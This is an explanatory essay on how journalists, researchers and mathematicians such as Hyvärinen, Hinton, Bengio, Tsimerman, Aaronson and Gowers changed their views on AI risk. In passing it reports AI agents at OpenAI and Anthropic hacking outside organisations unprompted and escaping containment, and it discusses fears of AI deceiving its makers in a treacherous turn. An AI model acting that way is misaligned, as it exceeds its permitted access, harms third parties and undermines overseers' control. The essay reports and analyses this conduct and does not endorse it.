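The journalist Dylan Matthews went to an EA Global conference in 2015 expecting to hear about malaria nets and caged hens, but found most people talking about AI. He warned in a Vox article that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the effective altruism movement. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews says it is now extremely obvious he was wrong. He had assumed that if the danger were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing for a shock. Karnofsky gave up much the same view after talking to machine learning researchers, whereas Matthews gave it up after AI became powerful and the institutions he had relied on had failed to anticipate it.

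Matthews also recalls three people he met at the conference. Chris Olah went on to co-found Anthropic, Amanda Askell shaped the character of its Claude models, and Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Matthews says he now trusts their community much more. Their success is good evidence that they were right to expect AI to matter, but weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe. He says his mistake was dismissing the subject, not disagreeing with them about how dangerous AI was. He also chose his examples knowing how their careers had turned out, and anyone at the conference who pursued AI for the same reasons but achieved little would be harder to remember. He discloses that he now works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

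A sceptic who replied to *The AI people have been right a lot* on the Effective Altruism Forum admitted to not wanting "to take the ego hit" of having been wrong. The sceptic also argued that AI companies would have done much of the safety research anyway because customers want reliable products. Another reply came from a former researcher at Giving What We Can who was already convinced that AI is dangerous, but had spent years opposing 80,000 Hours' decision to drop other causes and concentrate on it. This commenter now regretted much of that opposition.

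In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) explains, one by one, why he held his old beliefs and why they changed. He used to reason that machines had replaced nearly all the jobs of 1790 and people had become richer, so there would probably be something for him to do after AGI. If not, he would happily live on a state income, reading and giving parties. Then he started writing about the politics. Factory workers can sabotage machines and truck drivers can stop deliveries, so a government can't ignore them entirely. People whose work nobody needs have no such power, and he saw no reason a state would keep paying them. The essay follows a "then I thought, now I know" pattern, but readers can check its steps, and he allows that the old optimism about jobs may still prove right.

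Other writers were only partly persuaded. Constantin, in *Rethinking AI*, concedes that she seriously underrated the AI industry. For instance, she had thought that factory robots trained with AI would never be worth their cost. She still doubts that current models have the kind of goal-seeking that would lead them to protect themselves or gather resources. Michael Nielsen set aside a few weeks in 2023 to decide what he thought about the risk from superintelligence, but needed several months. His *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) presents the results as an imaginary interview, condensed from conversations with many people, because he had struggled to write them as an ordinary essay.

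### A data scientist who stayed unsure

In *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022), Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen describes reading the standard books, taking the standard course and still not knowing what she thought. She was better prepared to judge the subject than many newcomers, with a master's degree in computer science and several years of work on machine learning, mostly with language. She also helped to run EA Finland.

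Hyvärinen at first avoided the question. In 2019 a philosophy student recommended *Superintelligence* and the papers of Paul Christiano. She searched for Christiano and came across *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper in which Turner had found an idea after about twenty minutes. She saw a list of good practices that she thought industry would adopt anyway. She borrowed *Superintelligence* from the library but soon gave up on it. After that she told people she didn't know enough to have an opinion.

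Later she decided that she wasn't talented enough for her opinion to matter. An 80,000 Hours podcast episode seemed to confirm that AI safety needed people with PhDs from one particular group at a top university, which made her a little sad and relieved, though a student in her group heard the same passage and concluded that motivated people didn't need a PhD. She then told herself that other dangers, such as a lab leak, were more likely, until she noticed that she found dangers likely only in fields she knew nothing about.

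In 2021 some of her friends said her skepticism had made them take AI risk less seriously. She felt responsible and went back to reading about it. She finished *Superintelligence* and was less worried than before. Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might take its values from AIs built by aliens elsewhere in the multiverse made it hard for her to take even the sensible parts seriously. She liked Russell's *Human Compatible* much more, because it discussed existing technology and its equations "were actually math". It persuaded her that the subject wasn't nonsense, but the subject still seemed very far from any method she knew.

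She then joined AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course run by effective altruists in Cambridge. There she found herself speaking in what she calls a "me but AI safety compatible" mode, in which she knew the slang, referred to things she had read, liked HPMOR and talked about AI safety as something "we" should work on. After each meeting she felt relieved that nobody had noticed anything. What she heard changed only the opinions of the person she was pretending to be. Snow had found among American Buddhists that professing belief at a meeting did not make someone a convert. Hyvärinen describes the same thing from her own experience, though an interviewer who met her on the course might well have recorded her as a convert.

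She was also afraid of both possible answers. If AI safety was as important as her friends believed, nearly everyone who had taught her about AI or worked with her was wrong. If it wasn't, effective altruism had made an enormous mistake, and she might have to leave a movement she loved. Believing would have been convenient, since the field had money, people she admired and a use for her skills. She wrote that she would be better off emotionally if she could press a button and be convinced. She asked her friends whether they would still like her if she gave up on the question, and they said yes. She concluded that the pressure to have a good opinion came mostly from herself.

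The essay is vague about where she actually disagreed, but a reader drew it out by asking for three probabilities: that someone builds AGI within a hundred years, that it then becomes superintelligent, and that a superintelligence destroys humanity. Multiplying them gives the overall risk. Hyvärinen's figures were

0.01 × 0.99 × 0.80 ≈ 0.8%

and the reader's were

0.50 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 14%

Hyvärinen considered AGI more dangerous than the worried reader did, assuming anyone could build it. Nearly all of her doubt was about whether anyone could. She gave that estimate in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and based it on a feeling that methods like those in use at the time would not lead to AGI and that the necessary training data would be hard to collect. Her objection was about how fast the technology would advance, which Bostrom's reasoning about what a superintelligence would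 want did not address.

The course's designer replied that neither *Superintelligence* nor *Human Compatible* was very persuasive, and guessed that Hyvärinen was still unconvinced partly because her standards were unusually high. Another safety researcher thought she should work on something else and feel free to have no view. Hyvärinen wasn't ready to stop, and in a later reply, also collected in *All of Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen's Comments + Replies*, she wrote that her opinions "keep changing". Her forum profile describes her as "confused about AI safety".

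### Three people and one book

Hyvärinen's friends kept sending her links that had meant a lot to them but had no effect on her. Eventually she asked what they had read before they were convinced. The most common answer was that they had always thought AI was important, which was why they had started reading about it. If that is typical, many stories in which a book changes someone's mind have the order of events wrong, or at least start too late.

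To find better evidence, she asked on the course's Slack, an online chat service, for people who had a background in machine learning before they got into AI safety. Three such people replied. They had first heard of AI safety from different places, including 80,000 Hours and LessWrong, but all three said *Superintelligence* had deeply influenced them. This surprised her, and she wondered whether the book was a good introduction after all.

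One reader of Hyvärinen's post then remembered being contacted on Slack and objected, "I didn't mention Superintelligence at all". The reader had read the book years before and thought well of it. Hyvärinen replied that she had not counted this reader among her three answers, because she had understood from the original answer that the reader's interest in AI safety came before any work in machine learning. She had therefore not misreported the reader's answer. She said that one other person had never replied.

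The reader had studied a little AI at university first, which Hyvärinen hadn't known. She said that, knowing this, she could have raised the number to four, provided the book had influenced the reader. Otherwise the result would have been three out of four. So her report was accurate, but a result from so few people depends heavily on what counts as a background in machine learning. It also came entirely from people interested enough to take a course on AI safety. Hyvärinen had the right background and had read the same book, but it had put her off.

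### People who left

*I'm leaving AI alignment*, a LessWrong post, describes its writer's four-year attempt to become an independent researcher in alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with giving AI systems the right goals. Christiano paid for nine months of the work between January 2019 and January 2020. Two funds then rejected the writer's applications, and no organisation the writer knew of would hire a remote worker. The writer admits that the results were not good enough to persuade Christiano to keep paying, and that they had not got to know people who could vouch for them to the funds. The full title ends "you better stay", and the writer insists that nobody else should take this as a reason to give up. A later note mentions projects that "we're sponsoring" through an organisation called Ashgro, so the writer may still support the field despite giving up research.

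A former safety researcher who commented on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* was more relieved to leave. The commenter had been below the level of ability that some people thought necessary, and wished someone had said plainly that people below it shouldn't even try. The commenter now had a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning and was happy with it, and thought that pushing too many effective altruists into AI safety would make more of them suffer in the same way. Neither of the two people who left says the danger turned out to be imaginary.

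Some people leave AI companies because they are more worried about AI. *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic because he believed the race to build AI was putting humanity at risk. Leaving an AI company therefore doesn't always mean that someone has lost faith in the argument that AI is dangerous.

Matthew Barnett came to reject much of the argument. He worked at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, and left with two colleagues to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he listed ideas that made him more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* explains one of his reasons, which is how GPT-4 behaved. The model might have been hiding other motives, but he found it more plausible that good behavior learned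 in training carries over to new situations, as other skills do. He also expects advanced AI systems to work within existing institutions, much as genetically engineered people would, and not to overthrow them. He argues that faster progress in AI could save billions of lives through medicine, and that a pause would do little to prevent a violent takeover.

A critic pointed out that in 2023 Barnett had described humans gradually losing control to AI and called the prospect "very bad". The critic thought Barnett had since forgotten his own ideas for preventing it and was now justifying what he wanted to do. Barnett answered that his views had changed, but less than the critic inferred. He said he had worded the older comment badly, and that he objected to AIs seizing power but not to people handing it over through law and trade. Barnett plays down the break with his past, unlike Snow and Machalek's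 converts, who exaggerated theirs. His company gives him a reason to believe that automation is good, but safety researchers' careers depend on the opposite worry, so their motives need the same scrutiny.

Another LessWrong reader gave up the worry for a more technical reason. This reader had expected AI systems to deceive their makers, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. That fear rests partly on the idea that human values are so complicated that training would probably miss them. The reader came to think that these values are fairly simple, and that a program that really has the right goals differs from a deceptive one by only tens or hundreds of bits, each the answer to one yes-or-no question. The enormous amounts of data used in training could plausibly supply that many answers. The argument depends on this estimate of the difference, which nobody has a way to measure.

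Turner also rejected several standard arguments, but he stayed in the field. He first wrote *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* as a memo for a retreat. As an established researcher, he could criticise the case for catastrophe without having to leave, whereas Hyvärinen, a volunteer, feared that admitting her doubts might stop people from ever working with her.

### The people nobody interviews

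*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) used an estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers and a guess of at least 100,000 machine learning researchers overall. On those figures, at most three in a thousand worked on safety. Most of the others had probably never considered it, but some, though nobody knows how many, had read the books on it and decided against it.

Nonlinear's interviewer warned about this problem, and it limits more than advice to students. Suppose that 60% of safety researchers had read *Superintelligence* before they joined. That sounds impressive, but its meaning depends on similar people who stayed out. If 60% of them had read it too, readers were no more likely to join than anyone else. If only 10% had, the odds of joining were 13.5 times as high for readers:

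(0.6 / 0.4) ÷ (0.1 / 0.9) = 13.5

Interviews with researchers give only the first percentage. Even a large difference between the two would not prove that the book persuaded anyone because, as Hyvärinen's friends told her, people who already find AI important are more likely to read about it.

Leaving these people out also distorts how the field sees its own arguments. One person who replied to Hyvärinen had accepted *Superintelligence* almost at once and later realised how much of that acceptance rested on intuition. The commenter worried that people with different intuitions, even sound ones, would drift away without being able to say why, and that those who remained would find the arguments more obvious than they are. Researchers who study the field can repeat the mistake. For her master's thesis, *Alignment and safety challenges in a superintelligent AI landscape*, Jõemaa interviewed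 five people about their concerns, all recruited from online alignment communities. That suited a study of what such communities believe, but it could not show why other people never joined them.

Hyvärinen's essay briefly describes one of the missing people, a friend who researched algorithms and was outside effective altruism. He asked her for a reading list and read every book on it. He thought *Superintelligence* was "a bit nuts" but could see that Russell was no madman, and he couldn't understand why Russell was worried when a machine learning professor at their university wasn't. He said he might do more with effective altruism, but "this AI business is too weird, I'm gonna stay out of it."

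Finding more people like him would help, but only if they were willing to talk frankly. When a researcher named Mikkola interviewed members of the Helsinki effective altruism group in 2021, Hyvärinen was among them. She later thought they might have mentioned only "serious sounding stuff" such as donating and planning their careers.

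## Shock at what AI could do, from GPT-2 to the mathematicians of 2026

Hyvärinen's estimate of the overall risk, about 0.8%, was so low mainly because she gave only a 1% chance to anyone building AGI within a hundred years. Suppose a new AI system had persuaded her to raise that 1% to 50% and leave her other two figures alone. Her estimate would have become

0.50 × 0.99 × 0.80 ≈ 40%

She would not have needed a new argument about what a superintelligence would want. A capability jump, meaning a new AI system doing something observers had not expected so soon, can alarm even people who have known the arguments for years. They learn little from it about whether a much more powerful machine would be dangerous, but a good deal about how much time they may have to find out.

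Shock at what AI could do doesn't clearly fit any of Lofland and Skonovd's six conversion patterns. The nearest is mystical conversion, like Paul's on the road to Damascus, but this shock differs because millions of people can type the same question into a chatbot. Stories of shock are therefore easier to test than stories about books, since whole professions encountered the same AI systems in the same months and many of their members said publicly what they thought.

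### A student who copied GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program trained to predict the next word in text from the web, in February 2019. When OpenAI gave it an invented opening about scientists who find unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a fairly coherent news story. OpenAI held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Many researchers thought this was a publicity stunt.

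Connor Leahy, a computer science student in Munich, built his own copy of GPT-2 and announced that he would publish it. He thought people needed to learn quickly that they could no longer trust what they read. Several people contacted him to talk him out of it, including Buck Shlegeris, who was then at MIRI and was one of the three people Matthews remembered from the 2015 conference. In June 2019 Leahy wrote that he would not release the model. He had come to think that somebody would one day build an especially dangerous system, and that researchers should already be in the habit of holding back by then, though he had not concluded that GPT-2 was such a system. His copy also turned out to be weaker than the original.

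GPT-3, released in 2020, had much the same design as GPT-2 but was more than a hundred times larger, and it could often pick up a new task from a few examples. Leahy responded by starting EleutherAI with Leo Gao and Sid Black. Its volunteers trained similar models and gave them away, partly so that researchers outside the big companies could study them. In 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, a London company that works on alignment, and he became one of the field's more outspoken advocates for stopping the race to build superintelligence.

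GPT-2 first drew Leahy into making language models, much as an article about the dangers of AI had sent Bajgar to IBM. It also briefly made him important to people who worried about such models, and talking to them changed his mind about the release. Shlegeris would not have called him if he had only been impressed by GPT-2's unicorn story.

Joep Meindertsma, who ran a small software company in the Netherlands, was worried about AI long before ChatGPT. He traces the worry to reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but he kept running his company until the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out and a few weeks after the more capable GPT-4. Then he put the job on hold and founded PauseAI, a protest movement that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI projects. If an interviewer asked what had convinced him, he would cite Bostrom, though he would probably mention chatbots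 if asked why he had left work that particular spring.

### Hinton moves the date

Geoffrey Hinton had worked since the 1970s on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. Nearly all modern AI descends from that work. In May 2023 he announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer thought so.

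Hinton had been gloomy about such machines for years. The *New Yorker* reported a conversation he had with Bostrom at a scientific meeting in 2015. Hinton said he expected AI of this kind no sooner than 2070 and thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. He added that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

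The 2015 conversation is as useful for judging Hinton's account as the old blog posts are for judging Karnofsky's. It confirms that he already held the beliefs he later described, and it shows that what changed in 2023 was mostly his estimate of when the danger would arrive. He had been a pessimist who expected to die before then, and in 2023 he realized that he might not. Someone who read only the headlines that May could think he had been an optimist until he saw GPT-4.

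Hinton explained his reasons to *MIT Technology Review*. He had always assumed that the brain learned better than any computer, and that making neural networks more like brains would improve them. The new systems made him doubt this. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he estimated that the largest language models had no more than about one trillion. Yet he thought GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. On those rough figures, each of its connections held tens of thousands of times as much knowledge as a connection in the brain, so its training method might be better than the brain's way of learning.

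His other reason came from his work at Google, where he had been trying to design computers that would use as little power as a brain. In such a machine, as in a person, knowledge depends on the particular hardware and is lost with it. A digital model can run as thousands of identical copies, each learning from different material, and the copies can pool what they have learned by combining the changes to their connections. People have to explain things to each other in sentences, which is much slower.

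The comparison of connections is shaky, because nobody has a good way to count what a person knows, and much of the brain is used for seeing and walking. The point about copying seems sound, but Hinton could have made it in 2015 without any chatbot. GPT-4 seems to have made him take seriously a line of thought that was already open to him. Neither reason bears on whether the machines would want to harm anyone.

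Later that May he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He gave talks and interviews rather than taking up technical safety research, because at 75 he thought he was too old for work that required remembering so many details.

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, also changed his research. He had known the arguments for years, partly from students and from Russell's *Human Compatible*, but had thought that human-level AI was decades or even centuries away and that AI would do a lot of good first. He began to change his mind in the winter after ChatGPT's release, because a program could now converse well enough to pass for a person. He revised his estimate to between five and twenty years.

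In August 2023 Bengio published an essay on his website about the psychology of this change. He thought AI researchers found the danger hard to accept because it meant questioning their own role and the worth of their work. In his view, people's desire to see themselves as good affects their reasoning without their noticing. He included himself among those who had avoided thinking about the danger. A few months earlier, he had told the BBC that he felt "lost" about his life's work.

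This is a plausible explanation of why clever people might miss something, and scientists rarely offer it about themselves, but it can't show whether they did miss something. A sceptic could just as easily say that a famous man who fears his field is running ahead of him would enjoy being the one to save the world from it. The scientist's explanation resembles Wise's explanation of her own early resistance to AI risk, and calls for the same caution.

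In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in July he testified to the US Senate alongside Russell and Dario Amodei. He went on to chair an international scientific report on AI safety. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory trying to build an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. This design is fairly close to the "tool" that Karnofsky had accused the Singularity Institute of overlooking in 2012.

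LeCun, the third winner of the award, called the idea that AI might threaten humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He thought language models lacked too much of what makes an animal intelligent, and that people would design later systems to be safe. GPT-4's good behaviour reassured Barnett. Four well-informed people saw roughly the same machine and two of them were alarmed, so the machine can't fully explain their reactions. Those reactions also depended a good deal on what each man already believed about minds and about engineers.

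### Tsimerman and the calendar

On 23 July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a 38-year-old mathematician at the University of Toronto, received one of four Fields Medals, which are awarded every four years to outstanding mathematicians under 40. Within hours he told a press conference in Philadelphia that he was joining the safety team at OpenAI.

Tsimerman seemed a clear case of shock at what AI could do. In May an OpenAI model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Tsimerman had tried the problem himself, and he called the result "a really impressive piece of work" (Hemmadi, 2026). Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), a profile published on the morning of the medal, reports that he expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two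 years. He had stopped taking graduate students because he feared he would be preparing them for careers that might not exist.

But Tsimerman had already published his fear of extinction in 2025, in a paper with Andrew Critch. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* sorts the ways AI might kill all or nearly all of humanity and gives an example of each. Some scenarios start with people using or misusing AI, and others with AI escaping control. AI systems were then only just catching up with the best high-school students in mathematics competitions. The results that stunned mathematicians came in 2026, so they cannot have prompted the paper. Critch, a mathematician who had worked at MIRI and helped found CFAR, also gave Tsimerman a link to the rationalist community at least a year before the medal.

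Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* dates the concern even earlier, describing Tsimerman as increasingly uneasy about AI over the past decade. That may be true, but the description dates from the week in September when he announced a new institute, and founders have a reason to present their concern as long-standing. His paper with Critch is stronger evidence because he wrote it before he had a career change to explain.

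His behaviour in those years is harder to reconcile with alarm. He told Quanta Magazine that about two years before the medal he had realised he was close to winning it and had let himself become obsessed. He gave up side projects he enjoyed for ones that would impress a committee, and he posted eleven papers in 2024 and 2025. In January 2026 he learned that he had won. This suggests that his belief about extinction alone had not been enough to make him stop working. It doesn't show that he was insincere, since people with frightening beliefs mostly go on doing their jobs, as Wise did.

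Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, says Tsimerman made the move because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he liked and was very worried that AI could kill everyone. The events of 2026 largely explain his loss of hope for mathematics. His fear of AI predates them, though they may have made it more urgent.

The loss clearly mattered to him, because he has always liked being the first to solve a problem. "When you're zoomed in, you just want to win," he told Quanta Magazine. He has also stopped at the top before. He retired from competitions after a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2004, reasoning that he could only spoil his record. The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit remarked that there was no larger award left for him to win. On that reading, he would have been looking for something new in the summer of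 2026 whatever AI had done, and AI safety was the subject most readily available.

In Ultracold's *World's Best Mathematicians Discuss AI with Me*, a science journalist who talked to him for nearly an hour at the congress reports that he felt compelled to switch to AI research by the size of the risk, though he had not yet found in it the joy he found in mathematics. Ten days after the medal, he explained on the podcast TOE why he was grieving as he left. The episode notes describe his departure from academia as temporary, and Hemmadi says he took a leave from the university. Within three months, the story had lost some of these qualifications even in the memory of Gowers, who knows him but remembers an announcement that he was giving up mathematical research.

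Shorter versions also left out one of the reasons. Harvard Mathematics Department's *Jacob Tsimerman Receives 2026 Fields Medal* mentions only that he wants to keep powerful AI models from running amok. Anyone collecting accounts from notices this short would classify his motive as fear of catastrophe and miss the grief.

Tsimerman was open about why he wanted the attention. "I'm trying to direct people into AI safety as much as I can," he told Understanding AI the day after the ceremony. 80,000 Hours sponsored the article, *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

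### What his colleagues made of it

An anonymous mathematics professor told Coda Story that the appointment was "a dick move", and the German magazine Spektrum also reported harsh criticism. Luca Ambrogioni, who teaches machine learning, compared it to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager", which *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026) reprints.

The joke about Messi works only if his talent is worth most on the pitch, but Tsimerman argued that mathematics was about to change. If AI does overtake mathematicians within two years, a great problem solver who leaves gives up only two years of useful work. If Yu Deng is right, leaving means giving up far more. Deng, who won a Fields Medal on the same day, told the same press conference that AI would help mathematicians rather than replace them. He expected people to keep supplying new theories while machines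 handled the technical details, and he expected more of the work to count as technical details as the machines improved. Tsimerman answered that kind of hope by recalling that people had once said a machine that could talk would never do mathematics, and later that one that could win contests would never do research.

A more serious complaint concerns his employer. Joshua Grochow, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Coda Story that AI companies use mathematics as a sales pitch, suggesting that a machine able to solve the hardest thing people do can solve anything. On this view, a Fields medallist who joins such a company because its product frightens him is the best advertisement it could have. Ultracold similarly says that talk of danger helps the sellers by emphasising how powerful the product is, but adds that hearing such talk from a mathematician rather than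 a company spokesman was unsettling. When the journalist objected to "doomy" language, Tsimerman asked if she would say the same to someone warning about nuclear weapons.

He had told the *Toronto Star* that the best place to work on safety was inside a lab that builds AI. Neither he nor his critics can prove much. The company may benefit from his name, and he may still do useful work there. How critics weigh the two will depend on whether they think the danger is real. That summer's news gave his side some support. OpenAI and Anthropic had both just disclosed that agents they were running internally had hacked outside organisations without being told to.

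By early September, less than seven weeks after the announcement about OpenAI, Tsimerman was also co-founder and scientific director of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). The institute is not part of any company or university and will be based in the San Francisco Bay Area, with its first full research semester starting in January 2027. Hemmadi describes its aim as developing precise and reusable methods for quantifying the risks. Tsimerman thinks mathematicians suit the work because nobody yet has the right ideas for a safe superintelligence, and mathematicians are used to spending years on problems without knowing the answer. He also hopes for proofs that complicated systems of AI agents will not act in unintended ways. At the end of November, he made the case for mathematics to general readers in a *Time* article, *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman,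 2026).

The institute will skip peer review when it is in a hurry and publish through lecture notes and blogs. "We really aren't interested in credit at all," he told Be Giant, and he said MAISI would be thrilled if somebody else solved the problem before it opened. In July he had described a life spent trying to be first. A sociologist could read the contrast between these remarks as a sign of conversion, though a simpler explanation is that a person who thinks everyone may die has good reason not to care who prevents it.

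Most mathematicians who saw the same results did not follow Tsimerman. The reporter for Understanding AI talked to more than twenty people at the congress, from students to famous professors, and was surprised by how many were optimistic about their own work in the near future. Some used AI to search the literature or find examples, but planned the larger project themselves. Daniel Litt, also at Toronto, had imagined a library containing a proof of every theorem and excellent guides to explain them, and thought mathematicians would get straight to work in it. These mathematicians had nearly the same training as Tsimerman and saw the same evidence, which makes them a comparison group that collections of conversion stories usually lack.

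The mood darkened in the autumn as OpenAI published many more results. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, cried at night and woke his daughter, and said that the company had "annihilated my field of research". Steven Strogatz of Cornell cried while speaking to a reporter. Thompson (2026) collects these reactions in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* and calls them technological grief. Someone can grieve for their profession without fearing for humanity, and so see no reason to work on AI safety. They may even want to fight AI companies on other grounds, such as their treatment of human authors.

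Either feeling can still lead to the other. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post by a mathematician, says the doom is mostly about losing jobs. In 2025 the mathematician tried to explain to colleagues the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and got incredulous stares. In 2026 they still stared, but also asked, "So what should I do now?" The mathematician had no good answer. The question may well have been about careers, but if one of those colleagues joins MAISI in 2027, he will probably remember it as a question about extinction.

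### Aaronson holds himself to an old test

Scott Aaronson, who reviewed Chivers's book on the rationalists, is a theoretical computer scientist in Austin. In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing liquids can break down. It was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each in 2000. The 166-page solution cost at least about $15 million in computing and shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time if a smooth outside force acts on it. Mathematicians at New York University and Anthropic disputed how much of the credit was OpenAI's. The day after the news, Booth published the interview in which Jacob Coxon explained why he had left Anthropic.

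A week later, Aaronson (2026) recalled in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* what sceptics like him used to say around 2006. They thought it absurd that a superintelligence would emerge from some hacker's basement without warning. They expected to see signs first, such as AI agents escaping containment and conspiring to hack websites, and machines solving major mathematical problems, even the Clay ones. That would be the time to panic. Aaronson wrote that all of this had now happened, so his position was the cautious one of 2006 brought up to date, which he expressed as two and a half lines of the letter A.

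The argument has force because the sceptics set the test themselves. Anyone can decide after the fact that the latest achievement never mattered, and Aaronson accuses his colleagues of doing this year after year. But he may remember his own list as closer to recent events than it was. He gives it as the sort of thing "many of us would say", and someone recalling old predictions in a month when hacking agents and Clay problems are in the news is likely to recall those two. His 2008 blog post "The Singularity Is Far" does support his account of the general attitude.

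He had taken the subject seriously well before September 2026. In 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out, he took leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI, where he spent two years and devised a way to mark text so that a computer could tell an AI had written it. In the post he describes AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, as the first sign of what was coming, and the language models that followed as stronger signs. His alarm built up over a decade, and one can read the post as the moment he stopped qualifying it.

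Aaronson concludes that Yudkowsky was right about what the greatest challenge of their lifetimes would be, and that "you and I were *wrong* about it". But he says there is still enormous uncertainty about how things will turn out, and he does not endorse Yudkowsky's view that superintelligence built by present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Matthews limited his own admission of error in the same way. Solving a problem about fluids is excellent evidence that AI will be powerful, and the escaped agents are at least some evidence that its makers cannot fully control it.

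Much of the post is about his home life. When he puts his children to bed, he feels in the pit of his stomach that he can't imagine their future. His 13-year-old daughter has joked that she has perhaps two weeks left if she wants to be a mathematician. He no longer knows what to tell his graduate students about careers.

Snow and Machalek found that converts refuse comparisons, but Aaronson welcomes the comparison to religion that most AI safety researchers dislike. He agrees that AI doom sounds like an apocalyptic religion, that the rationalists look like a cult, and that Yudkowsky comes across as a prophet. But he says that people now have to believe only what is on the front page, not a prophecy. People sometimes ask him how, as a Jew, he gets along with evangelical neighbours in Texas who expect him to accept Christ at the Second Coming or go to hell. He replies that it is a very good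 deal to be allowed to wait until Christ has returned before accepting him.

### A book at a conference dinner

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 1998, helped to check one of OpenAI's proofs. Over the summer he wrote that even if AI improved no further, people would probably find it very hard to compete with it at solving problems. None of this made him worry much about extinction; he had always worried about climate change instead.

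Then Tsimerman asked him to join MAISI's scientific advisory panel. Gowers agreed, although he was no expert and was less concerned than Tsimerman, because he did not know how concerned he ought to be and wanted as many people as possible to think about it. He gives a short calculation in support. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved, with about 8.2 billion people in the world, would be

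0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million

The multiplication is sound, but its result depends on the 0.001, and nobody knows whether a better theory would lower the risk by that much, by a hundredth of that, or not at all. Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty to slow AI down would lower the risk far more, especially in the short term.

Gowers also decided that he had better read about the subject, and in his post of 16 October he explains why he had not done so before. Part of him had actively resisted, because he might find that he had moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. Suppose he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years. Could he then look his grandson, who was one and a half, in the face if he wasn't making a big effort to reduce it? (Grandchildren turn up in several of these stories.)

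It reminded Gowers of *Animal Liberation* by Peter Singer, whose *Practical Ethics* had started Emmons toward AI safety. Someone once told Gowers that anyone who read *Animal Liberation* would become a vegetarian. He never read it, and kept eating meat with only slight discomfort. Years later he cut down a good deal because of climate change, and then found that he cared more about the animals.

Gowers tells this as a story about avoidance, but it also shows that he tends to act first and work out his views later. He changed his diet for one reason and acquired another afterwards. With AI, he accepted a seat on the panel and then set out to learn whether the danger was real. Lofland and Skonovd would call this an experimental conversion. It is nearly the reverse of Tallinn's account, in which he checked the argument for bugs before asking how to help. Gowers's account of himself is also more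 believable because he admits to a motive that does him no particular credit, when he could easily have said that he had been busy.

Gowers had already discussed the argument with Yudkowsky once. In November 2024 Yudkowsky posted that he wanted a long recorded conversation with a well-known scientist who would press him on why credible people such as Hinton were worried, and somebody suggested Gowers. They recorded for three hours in January 2025, with the broadcaster Liv Boeree as host, but nobody has released the recording. Gowers guesses that this was because he did not take the risk nearly as seriously as Yudkowsky did and offered little more than beginners' objections. He also had some trouble with his sound.

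His main objection that day was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill us. He now places such points in the bottom layer of a debate, beneath the standard replies and the replies to those. He finds it disheartening when people who deny climate change repeat a bottom-layer argument whose answer takes two seconds to find, and he says he was doing the same about AI until recently. Yudkowsky had published a reply to this objection in 2008, in his essay on optimization processes. A very able listener thus spent three hours with the argument's best-known advocate without being convinced, though by his own account he was not yet trying to understand the argument.

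A dinner in early October had more effect. Gowers sat beside Jessica Wang, a mathematician who had also turned towards AI safety, and she gave him a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He had been avoiding it for the same reason he had avoided Singer's book, but had accepted that he would have to read it for the post he was trying to write. He finished it within 24 hours, thought it better than the reviews had led him to expect, and rebuilt the post around it.

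Within a fortnight of the dinner, he said that a colleague had asked him for a favour, another had handed him the book, and he had already resolved to read on the subject. In ten years, he may well say just that a book changed his mind. Developments in AI also played a part. Extinction became widely discussed while his first draft was stalled, and he had to throw the draft away, partly because he had been too lazy to look into an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had missed its more disturbing details. But he had watched AI do remarkable mathematics for months without opening the book.

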